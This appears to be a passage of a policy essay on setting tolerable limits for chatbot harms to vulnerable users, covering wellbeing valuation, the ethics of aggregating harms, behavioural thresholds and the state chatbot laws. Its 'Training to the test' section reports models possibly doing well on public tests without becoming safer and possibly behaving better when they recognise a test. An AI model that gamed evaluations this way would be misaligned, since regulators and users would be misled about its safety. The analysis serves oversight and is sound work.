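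A trial with 1,000 people, roughly the size of the MIT and OpenAI experiment on loneliness, could reliably detect only differences in life satisfaction of about 0.35 points or more. An average loss of that size among all 800 million users would be valued at about £3.6 trillion a year. So if a trial of this size finds no effect, the true effect could still be an enormous harm, an enormous benefit or zero. A very large survey would reduce random error but not bias. If a change in the order of the questions lowered everyone's answers by 0.01 points, it would look like a loss of 8 million WELLBYs, ten times the loss in the example.

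The Treasury expects analysts to check whether a value is still plausible when they scale it up to a whole population. It places almost no confidence in very small trials of relatively trivial interventions that use error-prone measures. OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* explains that the calculation needs life satisfaction scores from before and after the change. A company that had never surveyed its users could not collect the earlier scores afterward.

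Even with perfect data, the comparison with deaths would depend on how WELLBYs are converted into deaths. Instead of converting through money, an analyst could count the life satisfaction lost in each death. Suppose that each person who dies loses 40 years at 7 points (invented figures), or 280 WELLBYs, and that a score of 0 is no better than being dead. The 800,000 WELLBYs would then equal about 2,900 deaths instead of 4,600. Government values for deaths and for illness also come from separate studies. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework for estimating them together, so that departments can make consistent decisions.

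### Whether small harms can outweigh a death

The previous section weighed millions of users' lost minutes against the deaths a safeguard might prevent. That comparison assumes that enough small losses can outweigh a death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended this assumption in papers published in 1997 and 1998. His main argument starts from the claim that one death is less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, such as permanent paralysis. Those injuries are less bad than a still larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to mild headaches. If each group is worse than the one before it, the last must be worse than the first, so some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. For chatbot harms, the series might run from suicide through lasting psychosis and months of depression to a slightly lonelier year.

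Norcross also appeals to ordinary behaviour. Governments could save lives by lowering speed limits, but most people accept some extra deaths for the convenience of faster travel.

An opponent can reject one of the steps by holding that at some point a harm becomes too minor for any number of cases to outweigh the harm just above it. That point is hard to locate because neighbouring harms differ so little. An opponent can also deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step, but a regulator who accepted this might be unable to rank three policies consistently. The speed limit example is weak for a different reason. Drivers share both the risk and the convenience, so each can regard the trade-off as worthwhile for themselves, but most users who would lose a minute to an unnecessary crisis message are not the people whose lives such messages might save.

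The opposing view gives severe harms priority. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains that one moral requirement has lexical priority over another if breaking it once is worse than breaking the other any number of times. Many people think lives have this priority over headaches, and would refuse to kill an innocent person to spare any number of people a mild headache. One reason is that nobody with a headache has a complaint remotely comparable to the dead person's. A regulator who agreed would not let slight benefits to millions of users justify a death.

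The principle causes a problem when death is only a possibility. Standard decision theory multiplies the badness of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If every headache is equally bad, a death can outweigh any number of them only by being infinitely bad, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. Smith describes a doctor who can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the last, but under this theory all three are infinitely bad. Every version of a chatbot would also be infinitely bad, since each has some chance of contributing to a death.

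One way Smith considers to repair the theory is to count each further headache for less, so that the total never reaches the badness of a death. If the first headache counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a quarter and so on, the total always stays below 2, so a death can be valued at 2. But then equally painful headaches count differently. The tenth person's headache counts for 1/512 as much as the first person's, and if loneliness were counted the same way, the millionth lonely user would count for practically nothing.

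Another solution is to compare options on deaths first and consider headaches only to break ties. This lets the doctor choose the safest drug, but the slightest difference in the risk of death still overrides everything else. A regulator would have to choose a version of a chatbot that prevented one death in a thousand years over one that kept 40 million people from being lonelier for a year.

Some philosophers take a middle position, in which harms can be added up only against others of roughly similar severity. Many cases of severe depression could then outweigh a death, but no number of cases of slight loneliness could. This fits many people's intuitions, but Norcross's steps are a problem for this position too. Depression may be close enough in severity to death to be weighed against it, and loneliness close enough to depression. The regulator could then find that enough cases of loneliness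 outweigh a case of depression, and enough cases of depression outweigh a death, but no number of cases of loneliness outweighs a death.

### Ignoring very small risks

Someone who gives lives priority can avoid some of these results by ignoring very small risks. Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* defines a de minimis risk as one so small that a person may legitimately ignore it. Most people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, even though the trip carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If that risk is below the threshold, they can make the trip and still refuse to trade a life for any number of headaches. In the simplest version of the theory, the person removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%, and calculates as usual.

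The answer then depends on how a regulator groups the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in a million chance of death a year, and the hypothetical service exposes each user to slightly less than that. A regulator who considered each user separately could ignore the risk to all of them, but the service would be expected to cause nearly 800 deaths a year, so a regulator who asked whether it would kill anyone could not ignore the risk. This is a version of what Smith calls the disjunction problem. HSE's lower boundary avoids the worst of this problem because operators below 1 in a million must still follow good practice.

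Smith's solution adds a second concept of risk, based on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable. A regulator who applied it to chatbots might be able to ignore a death that followed a freak series of coincidences, but not one that followed months of encouraging replies, even if the two were equally improbable. The regulator would still have to decide what is normal for a product that changes every few months.

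Ignoring small harms is a separate proposal from ignoring small risks. In the earlier example, 8 million people are each certain to lose 0.1 points of life satisfaction, and a regulator might disregard the loss because nobody would notice it. But a person who used ten products with the same effect could lose a whole point, and under this rule none of the ten companies would have to act.

### Harms without a common unit

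Some changes may harm people without lowering their scores. A person who lets a chatbot make most of their decisions may feel more satisfied with life, because deciding is tiring. The WELLBY formula would count this as a benefit, although the person has given up some control over their life. QALYs have a similar gap. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), critics worry that QALYs leave out improvements in dignity and independence that matter deeply to people but are hard to quantify.

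Changed relationships are hard to count because they involve more than one person. If a user stops phoning an old friend, a survey of users will miss the friend's loss. Whether the change is a harm may also depend on the relationship, since some people would be better off with less contact.

When an effect has no money value, the UK government prefers counting it to describing it in words. Its example is effects on national security, which generally have no price. A regulator could likewise report how many users say they have lost touch with a friend without deciding what a friendship is worth.

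A regulator could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, such as suicides, psychotic episodes and severe dependence. A service would fail if it exceeded any of them. The regulator would not need to weigh one kind of harm against another to decide whether a service passes, and a company could not offset deaths with small improvements in satisfaction. But separate limits give no guidance on whether to adopt a safeguard that reduces one harm and increases another while keeping both within their limits. They also treat a service just below every limit the same as one that causes almost no harm.

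Severity bands reduce the number of limits by grouping harms that are about equally bad. Suppose the regulator sets two invented limits: one severe injury per million users a year, and an average loss of life satisfaction of 0.01 points. A large company could test the second limit with about 630,000 people in each group. For the hypothetical service, the limits would permit 800 severe injuries and a loss of 8 million WELLBYs. At official values, that loss is worth £104 billion, about 57 times as much as 800 deaths. A regulator who gives severe harms priority might accept this, but one who accepts Norcross's argument would conclude that the second limit was far too lax. The bands still imply an exchange rate between the two harms, which anyone can work out from the limits.

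The remaining option is to rely on judgement. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) advises that numbers should inform officials' judgement, not replace it. It also advises them to assess public concern, for example by asking whether a risk is unfamiliar, whether people understand how it causes harm, and whether the harm falls unfairly on one group. A regulator could use such questions to take account of lost autonomy or damaged friendships, which the formulas miss. Decisions would be less consistent, since two panels could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If each panel had to state which harms it gave the most weight, and why, a company or a bereaved family could at least compare those reasons with the ones the panel gave in earlier cases.

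## Limits on model behaviour instead of injuries

All the methods described so far require at least a guess at how many people a chatbot injures. A regulator who can't count injuries can instead limit something measurable that comes before them. For a chatbot, this would be a behavioural threshold, which limits how often the model responds in a specified unsafe way.

### How workplace limits work

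Safety regulators already set limits on exposure to chemicals instead of on the injuries they cause. HSE's *Workplace exposure limits* defines the British limits as concentrations of hazardous substances in the air, averaged over a set period. An employer can check compliance by sampling the air a worker breathes during a task, without waiting for anyone to fall ill. Only about 500 of the many thousands of substances used at work have a limit. If a substance is known to cause cancer, genetic mutations or asthma, the employer must also keep exposure as low as reasonably practicable.

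Setting such a limit requires knowing how the concentration relates to illness. The European Chemicals Agency's *Opinion on scientific evaluation of occupational exposure limits for Asbestos* (2021) works out this relationship for asbestos. Exposure at 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, the EU limit at the time, would cause about 125 fatal cancers per 100,000 people over their lifetimes, and exposure at a tenth of that concentration would cause about 12. The agency did not recommend a limit because it found no level below which asbestos is safe. It left EU bodies to decide how much extra risk was acceptable and look up the corresponding concentration in its table.

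Germany has decided how much risk is tolerable for carcinogens in general. Pallapies, in *Exposition-Risiko-Beziehungen für Kanzerogene*, gives the limit as 4 in 1,000 over a lifetime, assuming 40 years of full-time exposure, which averages 1 in 10,000 per year of work. According to DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers, German authorities set such standards on scientific grounds alone, while the EU also considers social and economic factors in its binding limits.

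The asbestos table draws on 22 studies of lung cancer and 13 of mesothelioma, a cancer that typically appears 30 to 40 years after a person first inhales the fibres. Asbestos causes more than 90% of mesothelioma cases, so the cause is unusually easy to identify. No illness is linked this closely to chatbots, and a model may be in use for only a few months. A regulator can count unsafe replies, but no comparable studies show how many injuries those replies cause.

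### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Developers of the most powerful AI models have a similar problem with catastrophic risks. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Under a capability threshold, a developer has to add safeguards once a model can do a specified thing, such as give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

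Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern the harm itself, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Capabilities are easier to test but are only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well prepared society is.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in three steps. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, maps the ways a model could lead to harm, and uses that map to find the capabilities at which the risk would become too high. They observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and neglected how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. Because risk estimates are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

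A limit on capabilities is the wrong kind of limit for psychological harm, because any modern chatbot can flatter a user or agree with a delusion, and the risk depends on how often it does so. More capable models don't necessarily behave better either. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra broke more of the study's rules on social behaviour than Grok 4.7 did, although both score higher on a general index of ability. Letting one model reason for longer before it answered made almost no difference. The three steps still apply to chatbots, but the last one should set a permitted rate of unsafe behaviour.

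### Deriving a behavioural threshold

Suppose a vulnerable user has *E* risky conversations a year, such as conversations about suicide, and the chatbot gives an unsafe reply in a share *r* of them. If each unsafe reply adds *h* to the user's chance of injury, the yearly risk is about *E* × *r* × *h*. Setting this equal to the tolerable yearly risk, *L*, gives the permitted rate:

*r* = *L*/(*E* × *h*).

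If the injury is death, *L* could be 1 in 10,000, HSE's limit for the public. With 50 risky conversations a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of death after each unsafe reply (both invented), the permitted rate of unsafe replies is 2%. If an unsafe reply is ten times as dangerous, the permitted rate is 0.2%. The table gives the permitted rate for other invented values.

| Risky conversations a year | *h* = 1 in 100,000 | *h* = 1 in 10,000 | *h* = 1 in 1,000 |
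|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No limit | 20% | 2% |
| 50 | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

In the top left case, the risk would stay below 1 in 10,000 even if every reply were unsafe. Someone who talks to the chatbot about suicide every night is closer to the bottom row, so the regulator has to decide which hypothetical user to protect before setting the rate.

The great advantage of a behavioural threshold is that it takes little data to check. By the rule of three, 150 risky conversations without an unsafe reply would show that the rate of unsafe replies is below 2%, and 1,500 would show it is below 0.2%. Detecting a doubling of the suicide rate, by contrast, would take about 235,000 people in each group for a year.

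The company has to measure the rate of unsafe replies in risky conversations, because an average over all messages would hide almost any failure. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a chatbot replied unsafely to a tenth of those messages, that would be only 0.005% of all its replies.

#### The missing number

Nobody has measured *h*, the extra chance of injury from an unsafe reply compared with a safe one. Counting deaths after unsafe replies would not be enough, because *h* depends on that comparison. A company could not ethically give people unsafe replies to measure it. But a model's replies are partly random, so similar messages sometimes get a safe reply and sometimes an unsafe one. Researchers could use past conversations to compare what happened to users who got each kind.

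Suppose that 1 in 50,000 users dies in the week after a safe reply, and that an unsafe reply raises that risk by 1 in 10,000 (both figures are invented). By the usual formula for trial size, researchers would need about 110,000 conversations with safe replies and the same number with unsafe ones. If the hypothetical service's 1.2 million vulnerable users each had 50 risky conversations a year, there would be 60 million such conversations, and an unsafe rate of 1% would produce 600,000 unsafe replies. Researchers would therefore probably have enough conversations. The company would still have to link them to death or hospital records, and the researchers would have to make sure that unsafe replies had not gone mainly to the users who were already most unwell.

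The formula also treats each unsafe reply as a separate danger. This works for a reply that describes a suicide method, but not for flattery, where the hundredth compliment may do more harm than the first. Asbestos researchers account for cumulative exposure by multiplying the concentration of fibres by the number of years a person breathed them. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a limit on how many flattering replies one person receives in a month.

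### What current tests measure

Several groups have published tests of how chatbots treat vulnerable users. In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three topics. Automated graders rated it 92% compliant with the company's rules on psychosis, mania and similar conditions, up from 27% for the previous version; 91% on suicide and self-harm, up from 77%; and 97% on emotional reliance, up from 50%.

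To make the messages in their test, EUDAIMONIA, realistic, Huang and colleagues searched a public collection of ChatGPT conversations for opening messages that had led the chatbot to break one of the test's rules, for example by flattering the user or presenting itself as a replacement for human company. They kept 322 of these messages and had language models write 647 more in the same style. Each message comes with a list of the rules that a reply might break, which makes 3,147 checks. Of 26 models, Grok 4.7 did best, failing 13.8% of the checks. The three most common failures across all the models were not saying they were AI when a user treated them as a person, offering themselves as a substitute for human relationships, and flattering the user.

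Other tests use one language model to play the user and another to grade the replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports 810 such conversations with nine chatbots. The researchers combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. They told the simulated user to provoke an unsafe reply within ten exchanges. The grader scored how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. The chatbots' behaviour was less concerning when the simulated user had no mental health problem.

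Most of these tests use a developer interface, without the instructions and filters that a company adds to its product. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* tested the public apps instead. It covers 960 simulated conversations of 20 exchanges each, with users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. At least five harmful behaviours appeared in 76.7% of conversations with Replika and in 85.0% to 92.5% of those with three Character.AI characters. The worst of these characters posed as a therapist. The figure was 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.7% for GPT-5.5. Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the danger in 85.0% of its conversations but produced five or more harmful behaviours in 82.5%.

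In the largest test, *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, and graded them on 22 safety criteria developed with clinicians. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the time, or 24.9% when the researchers added an instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. The instruction reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but the chatbots still missed indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager objected to a refusal and kept asking.

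A regulator with a 2% limit could not apply it directly to any of these results, because each test counts something different.

| Test | What it counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Failure to comply with company rules in difficult conversations | 3% to 9%, depending on the topic |
| Huang and colleagues | Rule checks failed in the first reply | 13.8% |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | Average concern, scored from 1 to 10 | 1.02 |
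| *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours | 10.0% |
| Mock and colleagues | Criteria failed in at least one version of a scenario | 7.5%, with the added instruction |

The choice of what to count can change the verdict on the same conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least five harmful behaviours in 10.0% of its conversations but at least one in 46.7%. In SAFE-Teen, a chatbot fails a criterion if it fails in any version of the scenario, so running more versions gives it more chances to fail.

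None of these tests links a chatbot's behaviour to a later injury. Huang and colleagues say a violation is behaviour that earlier research associates with risk, not a demonstrated harm. In the audit's title, "clinically validated" means that clinicians' ratings agreed to some extent with the automated ones. The researchers did not design the audit to predict what would happen to individual users.

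*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* comes closest, because it starts from 18 reported cases of serious harm. Researchers at MIT used them to generate 2,160 similar scenarios and simulated 157,054 exchanges with four models. A language model judged that 37% of the graded replies made further harm more likely, but the users were simulated, so the study couldn't observe actual harm. Starting from injuries can show what dangerous replies look like, but it can't provide *h*, because that would also require counting the people who received similar replies and were fine.

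### When clinicians disagree

Clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is unsafe, whereas fibres in an air sample look much the same to any trained analyst. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to people with serious mental health problems, and the reviewers agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time.

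In the audit, 27 clinicians rated the chatbots' replies. The correlation between two clinicians' scores for the same replies was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between a clinician's scores and the automated grader's was 0.49, so the researchers concluded that the grader was at least as reliable as another clinician. Matching another clinician's reliability is a low standard if the clinicians are inconsistent.

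SAFE-Teen's automated grader matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of those cases were about whether a criterion applied. In the 58 cases about the quality of a reply, agreement was more moderate, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These disagreements matter most when the limit is low. Suppose a chatbot replies unsafely in 1% of risky conversations, and the grader flags all of those replies but also 3% of the safe ones (invented figures). The measured rate would be about 4%, so the chatbot would fail a 2% limit that it meets. With a more lenient grader, it would pass. The regulator therefore has to specify the grader as well as the limit, and recheck both whenever it changes the grader.

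Clinicians agree more when the criteria are concrete, like those Judd and colleagues used. Six experts reviewed the companion-app researchers' definitions of harmful and protective behaviour, but did not grade the transcripts. At least five endorsed each definition except "substituting professional care", which only four accepted. A regulator could set a strict limit on behaviour that nearly everyone condemns, such as describing a suicide method, and a looser one on behaviour that clinicians dispute, such as expressing affection.

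### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

Test designers choose difficult conversations because easy ones reveal little about a good model. OpenAI selected conversations that were likely to produce a bad reply, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Huang and colleagues found their 322 real messages by searching 1.4 million in English. A model that fails 10% of such a test might fail far less often with real users.

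To convert a test result into a rate for the threshold, the company would also need to know how common hard conversations are. Suppose a chatbot replies unsafely in 9% of hard conversations and 0.5% of other risky ones (invented figures). If 5% of vulnerable users' risky conversations are hard, the overall rate is about 0.9%, within the 2% limit. If half are hard, it is about 4.8%. The same chatbot could therefore pass or fail depending on who uses it.

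Improvement on a hard test may not match improvement in real use. On OpenAI's test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, but OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance, the reductions were 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, they were similar, at 61% on the test and 65% in traffic. OpenAI gave only the reductions for traffic, not the failure rates, so an outsider could not compare those rates with a limit.

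A regulator could require both kinds of measurement. Hard tests can find faults before a release, when there are no user conversations to sample. After the release, the company could draw a random sample of the conversations its detector flagged as risky and have independent clinicians grade them. The sample would still omit risky conversations that the detector missed, including those of people who hide their distress.

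### Training to the test

If a company must pass a test before releasing a model, it has a reason to train the model on that test. The model might then learn to do well on the test without becoming safer in general. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026 but kept a second set of 229 longer conversations secret. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, both released that September, had the lowest failure rates on both sets, which suggests that their improvement was not limited to the public messages.

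The public scores were a less reliable guide for some other models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on the public messages but 11th and 14th on the secret conversations, mostly because they flattered users and imitated human speech more often in the secret set. A company could therefore choose whichever test favoured its model. The difference in rank doesn't show that anyone trained the models on the public messages, because the two sets differ in length as well as secrecy.

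A model might also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. The audit's researchers found no case in which a chatbot did so, and clinicians rated only 1% of the simulated exchanges as clearly artificial. But a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Occasionally checking the results against real conversations would help reveal this.

Training a model to pass a test can also produce replies that meet a rule without helping anyone. In SAFE-Teen, the added instruction greatly reduced outright failures on emotional dependence, but the share of replies that only partly met the criterion rose from 42% to 67%. A company judged only on its failure rate would have little reason to improve those replies.

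A limit on unsafe replies alone would also reward a chatbot for refusing every personal conversation. The companion-app test counts a conversation as safe if it contains no harmful behaviour, even if the chatbot does not offer adequate support. SAFE-Teen avoids this by counting missed warning signs and missing help as failures too. A regulator would also need to limit these omissions.

### Conversations that last for months

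The simulated conversations in these tests mostly last 10 or 20 exchanges, but Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT for months. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one reply in 1,000 is unsafe and that a user receives 3,000 replies over several months. A test of 20 replies would have a 98% chance of containing no unsafe ones, but the user would receive about three.

The rate may also rise during a conversation. In the audit, the chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, particularly with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. OpenAI reports that its models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations that it chose for their difficulty, but a 5% failure rate would exceed the 2% limit in the example. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations don't capture long-term use.

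Simulating months of conversation would be slow, and the simulated user might become less realistic over time. A faster method is to give a model the earlier part of a real conversation and grade what it writes next, as Huang and colleagues did with their secret set. Researchers could do the same with long transcripts donated by patients. The earlier replies would come from a different model, so the test would show how the new model responds to a user who is already deteriorating, but not whether it would have led the user there.

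A regulator could also focus on the point where a conversation starts to go wrong. In the audit, researchers took conversations in which a chatbot had given a seriously concerning reply, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning, and the difference was still detectable five exchanges later. The simulated users did not have months of shared history with the chatbot, so the effect might be weaker in real cases. But if it holds, a limit on how often a chatbot continues an early mistake would be easier to test than a limit on everything it writes in a year.

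### Limits that trigger an investigation

As long as *h* is unknown, a chatbot that exceeds a behavioural threshold may not have injured anyone, and withdrawing it could cut off people it helps. The regulator can still use the threshold to decide where to look. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes thresholds for dangerous capabilities as signs that a model needs "deeper inspection" and sometimes stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues similarly suggest that exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests with outsiders involved.

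A regulator could use the range of uncertainty about *h* to decide when to investigate a chatbot and when to order its withdrawal. Suppose experts agreed that *h* was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 (an invented range). For a user with 50 risky conversations a year, the permitted unsafe rate would then be between 0.2% and 20%. A chatbot with an unsafe rate above 20% would exceed the tolerable risk even if *h* were 1 in 100,000, so the regulator could order the company to withdraw or repair it. A chatbot with a rate below 0.2% would be within the limit even if *h* were 1 in 1,000. The regulator would investigate chatbots with rates between the two.

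An investigator would read a sample of the unsafe conversations, find out which users had them and ask what change in the model had caused them. Whatever the rate of unsafe conversations, the company would have to correct any fault it could fix at reasonable cost, much as employers must with exposure to carcinogens. For a few kinds of reply, such as instructions for suicide, a single confirmed case might be enough to start an investigation.

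The investigator could also follow up users who received unsafe replies, with their consent, and compare them with similar users who received safe ones. Over time this would narrow the range for *h* and bring the two limits closer together. If *h* turned out to be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000, for example, the regulator would investigate rates between 1% and 4%, and could act on any higher rate without waiting for more evidence.

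## Who should set the limits

The worked examples have left every decision to an unnamed regulator. JCOTS reports that Virginia, for example, has no agency with the technical expertise to enforce an AI law, and that the attorneys general who enforce chatbot laws elsewhere often lack resources. Companies, legislatures, courts, clinicians and bereaved families could each make some of the decisions instead.

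### Three separate tasks

Limiting harm requires estimating how much a service does, choosing how much is tolerable, and checking that the service stays within the limit. Better evidence could establish whether the hypothetical service causes 800 deaths a year, but deciding whether its benefits to 800 million users justify those deaths depends on values. Whoever checks the service needs access to the company's records and must be independent of the company.

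One body can estimate a risk and another can decide how much of it to tolerate. For asbestos, the European Chemicals Agency estimated the risk and left other EU bodies to choose a limit. In Britain, ministers rather than the Health and Safety Executive judged how much risk was tolerable at Canvey Island.

A body that both sets the limit and estimates the harm can adjust either to suit itself. Suppose the company behind the hypothetical service sets a limit of 300 deaths a year and then estimates that it causes 400 (invented figures). It could make the service safer, but it could also raise the limit to 500 or switch to an attribution method that lowers the estimate to 250. An outsider who saw only the final report would find a service within its limit in all three cases.

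### What older industries do

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. Companies have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors from the government or an independent body check them repeatedly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires operators to show that a reactor has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of damage to its core, and less than a 1 in a million chance of a large release of radiation. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation relies less on numbers and judges each site's safety case separately.

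The main advantage of having a regulator set the limits is that every company of the same kind in a country follows the same rules, so none can gain on its competitors by tolerating more risk. The main objection is that nobody elected the officials who make the value judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Layfield's answer, in the Sizewell B inquiry, was to open HSE's guidelines to public debate.

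The frequency of updates is a further problem for chatbots. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. If an agency took, say, three months to approve each update, it would still be examining one when the next arrived. It would have to approve the company's testing methods instead, and check afterwards that the company had used them.

Behrens and Özcan find that AI companies mostly govern themselves and that government oversight rests largely on voluntary commitments. They also point out that other industries often came under strict limits only after a disaster. The United States introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Grand Teton Dam in 1976.

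### Companies

Companies have the best data and can change a chatbot overnight. Several have added safeguards without a law requiring them. According to JCOTS, OpenAI uses software to predict which users are under 18 and restricts what its chatbot will do with them, and Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for minors in 2025. JCOTS cites these measures as evidence that safeguards are technically feasible. But Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, rated the chatbots of all the companies JCOTS lists as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". A company whose income depends on how much people use its product also has a reason to set a lenient limit.

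For severe risks, the commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 leave the thresholds largely to the companies themselves. The EU's arrangement is more detailed but does the same. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says its safety chapter concerns only the few companies that make the most advanced models. The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Instead, a company that signs must define measurable tiers for each "systemic" risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to such models, justify which tiers it considers acceptable, add a safety margin, and hold back any model that fails the company's own test.

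CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must at least fix their criteria in advance, so they can't relax them just before a release. Companies can still revise the criteria at other times, but they must record what they changed and why, and show the new version to the EU's AI Office within five working days. In the earlier example, these rules would not stop the company from raising its limit from 300 deaths to 500, but the AI Office would know about it.

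The Code covers psychological harm only loosely. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The definition of manipulation concerns strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, so it poorly fits a chatbot agreeing with one user's delusion. "Public mental health" appears in a list of examples that companies must draw on when they look for other systemic risks. A company could argue that dependence and delusion aren't systemic risks, because older and weaker models can flatter people too. The AI Office could reply that the Code also treats the number of users as a source of risk. If a company accepted that the risk was systemic, it could choose its own kind of limit, such as a maximum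 rate of unsafe replies.

Experts outside the companies dislike this arrangement. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 specialists from universities, government, business and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
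| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The participants agreed almost unanimously that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They preferred to have compliance checked by accredited independent bodies (1.28) rather than by state bodies (0.89) or the companies (0.79). They also supported an ALARP test for risks between the acceptable and unacceptable levels (0.90).

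The survey was about advanced AI in general, and experts on cyberattacks or biological weapons may know little about loneliness. The popularity of panels is also less informative than it looks, because each participant could imagine a panel that gave people like them a strong voice, and the question did not specify whose view would prevail if the company and the bereaved families disagreed.

### Legislatures and the new chatbot laws

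An elected legislature has the best claim to choose a tolerable level of harm, because voters can remove its members. Even the industry accepts this in principle. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed an early version of a chatbot bill unless legislators amended it, but it praised the legislature, in contrast to a ballot initiative, as the place where everyone concerned could discuss the right balance.

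In practice, companies help write the rules. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to word state laws to exempt some of their main products. JCOTS reports that several advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's 2025 chatbot law, SB 243, after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games. Many other states then used that law as a model.

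JCOTS counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws of several kinds by the end of July 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) covers a narrower group of 12 laws. All 12 require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Ten add protections for minors, such as blocking sexual content and discouraging emotional dependence. Nine of the 12 don't take effect until 2027, so nobody can yet say how well they work.

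Two states have since gone further. On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors may talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must also assess the risks to children and submit to independent audits. OpenAI supported the law, and Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, treats the company's part in the negotiations as a change in its approach to state regulation.

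New York's governor signed a law on 28 October that bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature in companion chatbots for users under 18. These include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can sue, and a court could order the company to pay damages or shut the chatbot down. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

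#### Whether any law sets a tolerable level

The new California and New York laws consist mainly of safeguards, audits and prohibitions. None of the provisions that Tobey and colleagues describe sets an explicit limit on how many injuries, or how much risk, a chatbot may cause. The laws still imply limits, but someone else has to work them out.

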